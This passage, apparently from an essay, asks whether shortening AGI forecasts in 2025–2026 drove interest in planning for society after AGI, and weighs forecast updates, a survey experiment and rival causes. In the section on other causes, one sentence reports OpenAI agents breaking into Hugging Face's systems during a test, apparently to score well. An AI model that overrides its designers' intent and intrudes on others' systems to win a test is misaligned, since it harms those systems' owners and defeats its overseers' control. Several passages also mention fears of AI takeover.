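The May 2026 announcement of the third workshop, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, has the same title but is more urgent. It describes what AGI will do to civilisation as "an increasingly pressing question" and asks what people should be doing now. It doesn't explain why the question has become more pressing. An earlier expected date for AGI would explain it, but so would the spread of AI through ordinary workplaces.

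Stated reasons are weak evidence either way. Someone with a structural argument has good reason to leave dates out, since a reader who expects AGI in 2070 might otherwise stop reading, while someone who wants quick action has a reason to start with the nearest date they can defend. The workshop organisers may well have had 2030 in mind, and Drago and Laine might well have written much the same essay without METR's chart.

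People can also reject the earliest dates and still want much more preparation. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6 per cent chance of being right, but said in the same post that society was "massively underpreparing" for the risks of such systems. If many people hold both views, the laboratories' dates of 2026 and 2027 were less important to the new interest than the broader change from "not in my lifetime" to "perhaps within ten or twenty years".

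### How forecasts moved after August 2025

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some forecasters who had expected faster progress pushed back their dates for AGI. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the start of 2028, and that full automation of AI research before then would now probably need a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trend.

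In the same post, the author acknowledged a reasonable case for becoming more confident that full automation would come by 2033, because METR's trend had continued at a fast pace, but thought other evidence outweighed it. Even so, the lengthening of timelines mostly reduced the chance of AGI in the next two or three years, and left forecasts much shorter than they had been in 2020.

The *AI 2027* team also moved its forecasts later. Eli Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, after the team corrected its timeline model. By the start of 2026 the team was forecasting an "automated coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could make that choice while its engineers were still useful, so the milestone is easier to reach than it sounds. Kokotajlo's median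 for this milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, shortened the forecasts again, moving Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. After METR revised its tasks and tested newer models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long AI's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

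Kokotajlo also changed his view of what an automated coder requires. He had thought it would need an 80 per cent time horizon of three years, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year, as the AI Futures Project explains. Since $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$, the lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if each doubling takes four months. That is roughly a third of the year and a half by which his median moved, or less if doublings speed up, as he expects. So part of the shift came from a new judgement about how capable AI has to be, and the rest from evidence about how fast it was improving.

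The April forecasts were still longer than the team's original ones. A commenter on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) noted that they fell between the original forecasts and those from the last quarter of 2025.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines and a new method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had become dissatisfied with time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one is doubling, since an uplift of one means that AI doesn't help. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, one doubling would make them twice as fast and a second would make them three times as fast.

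A much larger change followed on 5 November, when METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That matches 80 per cent of a doubling, since $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$. In Kokotajlo's model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4 per cent chance. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

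All six of the update's authors now thought that, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down, a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The six also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

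They used several methods to reach these dates. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", or how well it chooses what to work on, gave July or September 2027. Company employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The team's full model gave February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and later dates when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. Several of these methods depend on the same METR estimate or on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

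Few people can check that estimate. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because the company considered it proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). One of the METR authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. OpenAI published richer data the same month and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its rate of progress.

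The technology writer Ramez Naam also thinks the dramatic forecasts rely too much on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would have predicted. OpenAI's employees still valued the help, and many used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

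Part of the disagreement probably arises because AI is far better at work whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tests. Its author had expected it to be only four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon appears to be a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. If both estimates are right, the same systems have a horizon 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked tasks as on randomly chosen company tasks.

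Zvi took a position between the two camps. He put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at not far below 50 per cent, and complained that some people were treating a serious possibility as their baseline. He also thought many of them were only then responding to evidence the companies had published months earlier.

Most experts never had short timelines. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel chose 2050 in June 2026, when the AI Futures Project's forecasts had begun to shorten again. If short forecasts caused the new interest in society after AGI, they probably did so through a fairly small group of people who held them or took them seriously.

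### Whether interest followed the forecasts

Interest in society after AGI did not fall when forecasts lengthened. The table shows the AI Futures Project's forecasts alongside work on the subject from the same period.

| Date | Forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland | Work on society after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | Restrepo's chapter on wages in October and the San Diego workshop on 3 December |
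| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 or mid-2030 | The Berkeley workshop planned for 23 and 24 May |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | *AI 2040* published on 9 July |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Renewed calls to pause AI development |

*AI 2040* is the best example of persistence, because the plan took so long that the team must have kept working on it while its own dates for AGI were moving later. The change was public by January 2026, when the AI Futures Project (2026) published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

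This persistence shows that the work didn't depend on forecasts getting shorter every few months, but it is little evidence of whether shorter forecasts started it. Organisers of a workshop timed to coincide with a large December conference have to find a venue and invite speakers months earlier. Researchers who have spent a year on a subject have colleagues and unfinished papers in it, and would probably continue even if they wouldn't choose to start now.

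The forecasts also lengthened too little to give anyone much reason to stop planning. Lifland's median for AGI moved from about six years away to about eight, both counted from 2025. On the earlier lead-time calculation, this reduces the harm of a five-year delay to a five-year reform from 25 percentage points to 23. A planner who followed the forecasts would have acted much as one who ignored them, so late 2025 is a poor test of which kind of planner was more common. A better test would need forecasts to return to 2060, and then enough time for projects to end and organisers to decide whether to begin new ones.

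Timelines shortened more in November 2026, but this seems to have first drawn attention to whether superhuman AI could be built safely, rather than to planning for society after AGI. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they did not think companies were on track to align a superhuman researcher. Zvi wrote that he hadn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027.

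Paul Christiano is the clearest example of the change of subject. In May he was due to talk about a reasonably good future at the Berkeley workshop. In November he gave three days of talks on the current situation and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. He was on OpenAI's board by then but was speaking for himself. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government.

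The lead-time calculation predicts this. If AGI is only a year or two away, a week of work is better spent preventing a takeover or gaining time than starting a slow reform. Shorter timelines may therefore have in 2025 increased interest in society after AGI, and in late 2026 drawn some people away from it.

The evidence for the second half of that claim is a few weeks of reactions, mostly from people who already worried about AI takeover. They were responding both to a forecast date and to METR's report that AI was speeding up its own development. They also don't always agree on what they fear. When Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction, while others mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

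### Telling the public a nearer date

Politicians would have more reason to plan for society after AGI if hearing that it was close worried voters. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested for this effect in an experiment on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*.

Menon and Zhang randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted AI could replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing, each with a different arrival date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, reported how worried they were about job loss, and gave their views on policies including retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

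Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about losing jobs or support for any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the fourth group, but no change in policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) calls this increase in concern modest.

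The same news article states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. Further down, it reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that people who read the 2060 date worried more about job losses within the next decade than people who read the 2026 date.

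Menon and Zhang suspect that participants found 2060 more believable than a nearer date. A nurse who hears in March 2024 that AI may replace her by 2026 can look around her ward and decide that the experts are wrong. If so, the experiment measured how people respond to a forecast they reject, and a near date might worry them more once they had seen AI do part of their job.

Many participants may also have learned nothing new from the 2026 date. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that Americans' median forecast for AGI was already only two years, and that 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than people. In Sweden, however, only about 28 per cent of the 1,026 people surveyed for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) expected AGI at all.

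With four equal groups of about 610 people, the experiment would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.16 standard deviations between any two groups, or about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split. The results therefore count against the idea that one announcement of a near date transforms public opinion. But the experiment could easily have missed a shift of three or four points, which would matter in a close election.

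The experiment is harder to apply to the people who organised workshops and wrote plans, because they had followed AI forecasts for years, whereas the participants read one short text and answered questions straight afterwards. The results are more relevant to future public support for those plans. A citizens' dividend or a tax on AI would need voters' support, and a frighteningly early forecast may not win it. Menon and Zhang note that earlier research on other risks similarly found that making a danger feel closer does not necessarily make people support policies against it.

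### Other causes of the new interest

Visible AI agents are probably the strongest rival explanation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. A programmer who watches it finish an afternoon's work can wonder about wages without having read a forecast. The product came out too late to explain the papers of early 2025, but it could have helped sustain interest afterwards. Agents also lead forecasters to shorten their timelines, as Kokotajlo did in April 2026, so forecasts could shorten while interest grew without either causing the other.

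Interest in society after AGI may also have grown because AI models seemed well behaved. People who talked every day to polite chatbots that mostly did what they asked may have become less worried about alignment and more curious about what would follow it. The December workshop's assumption that people will be able to control or align AI fits this explanation. This would also help explain why the mood changed in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, apparently because they prioritized scoring well over doing what their designers wanted.

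Fading hopes of a coordinated slowdown could have had a similar effect, since someone who thinks nobody will stop AGI has more reason to prepare for it. But *AI 2040* combines an international slowdown with one of the most detailed accounts of life after AGI, so people can take an interest in life after AGI without giving up on a slowdown.

Some companies also state openly that they want to automate all work, which raises the question of how people would get an income, whenever AGI arrives. OpenAI's definition of AGI already suggested this aim before 2025. That year, Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that pursues the full automation of the economy. Erdil himself had long timelines, and people could object to the company's aim without believing that AGI was close.
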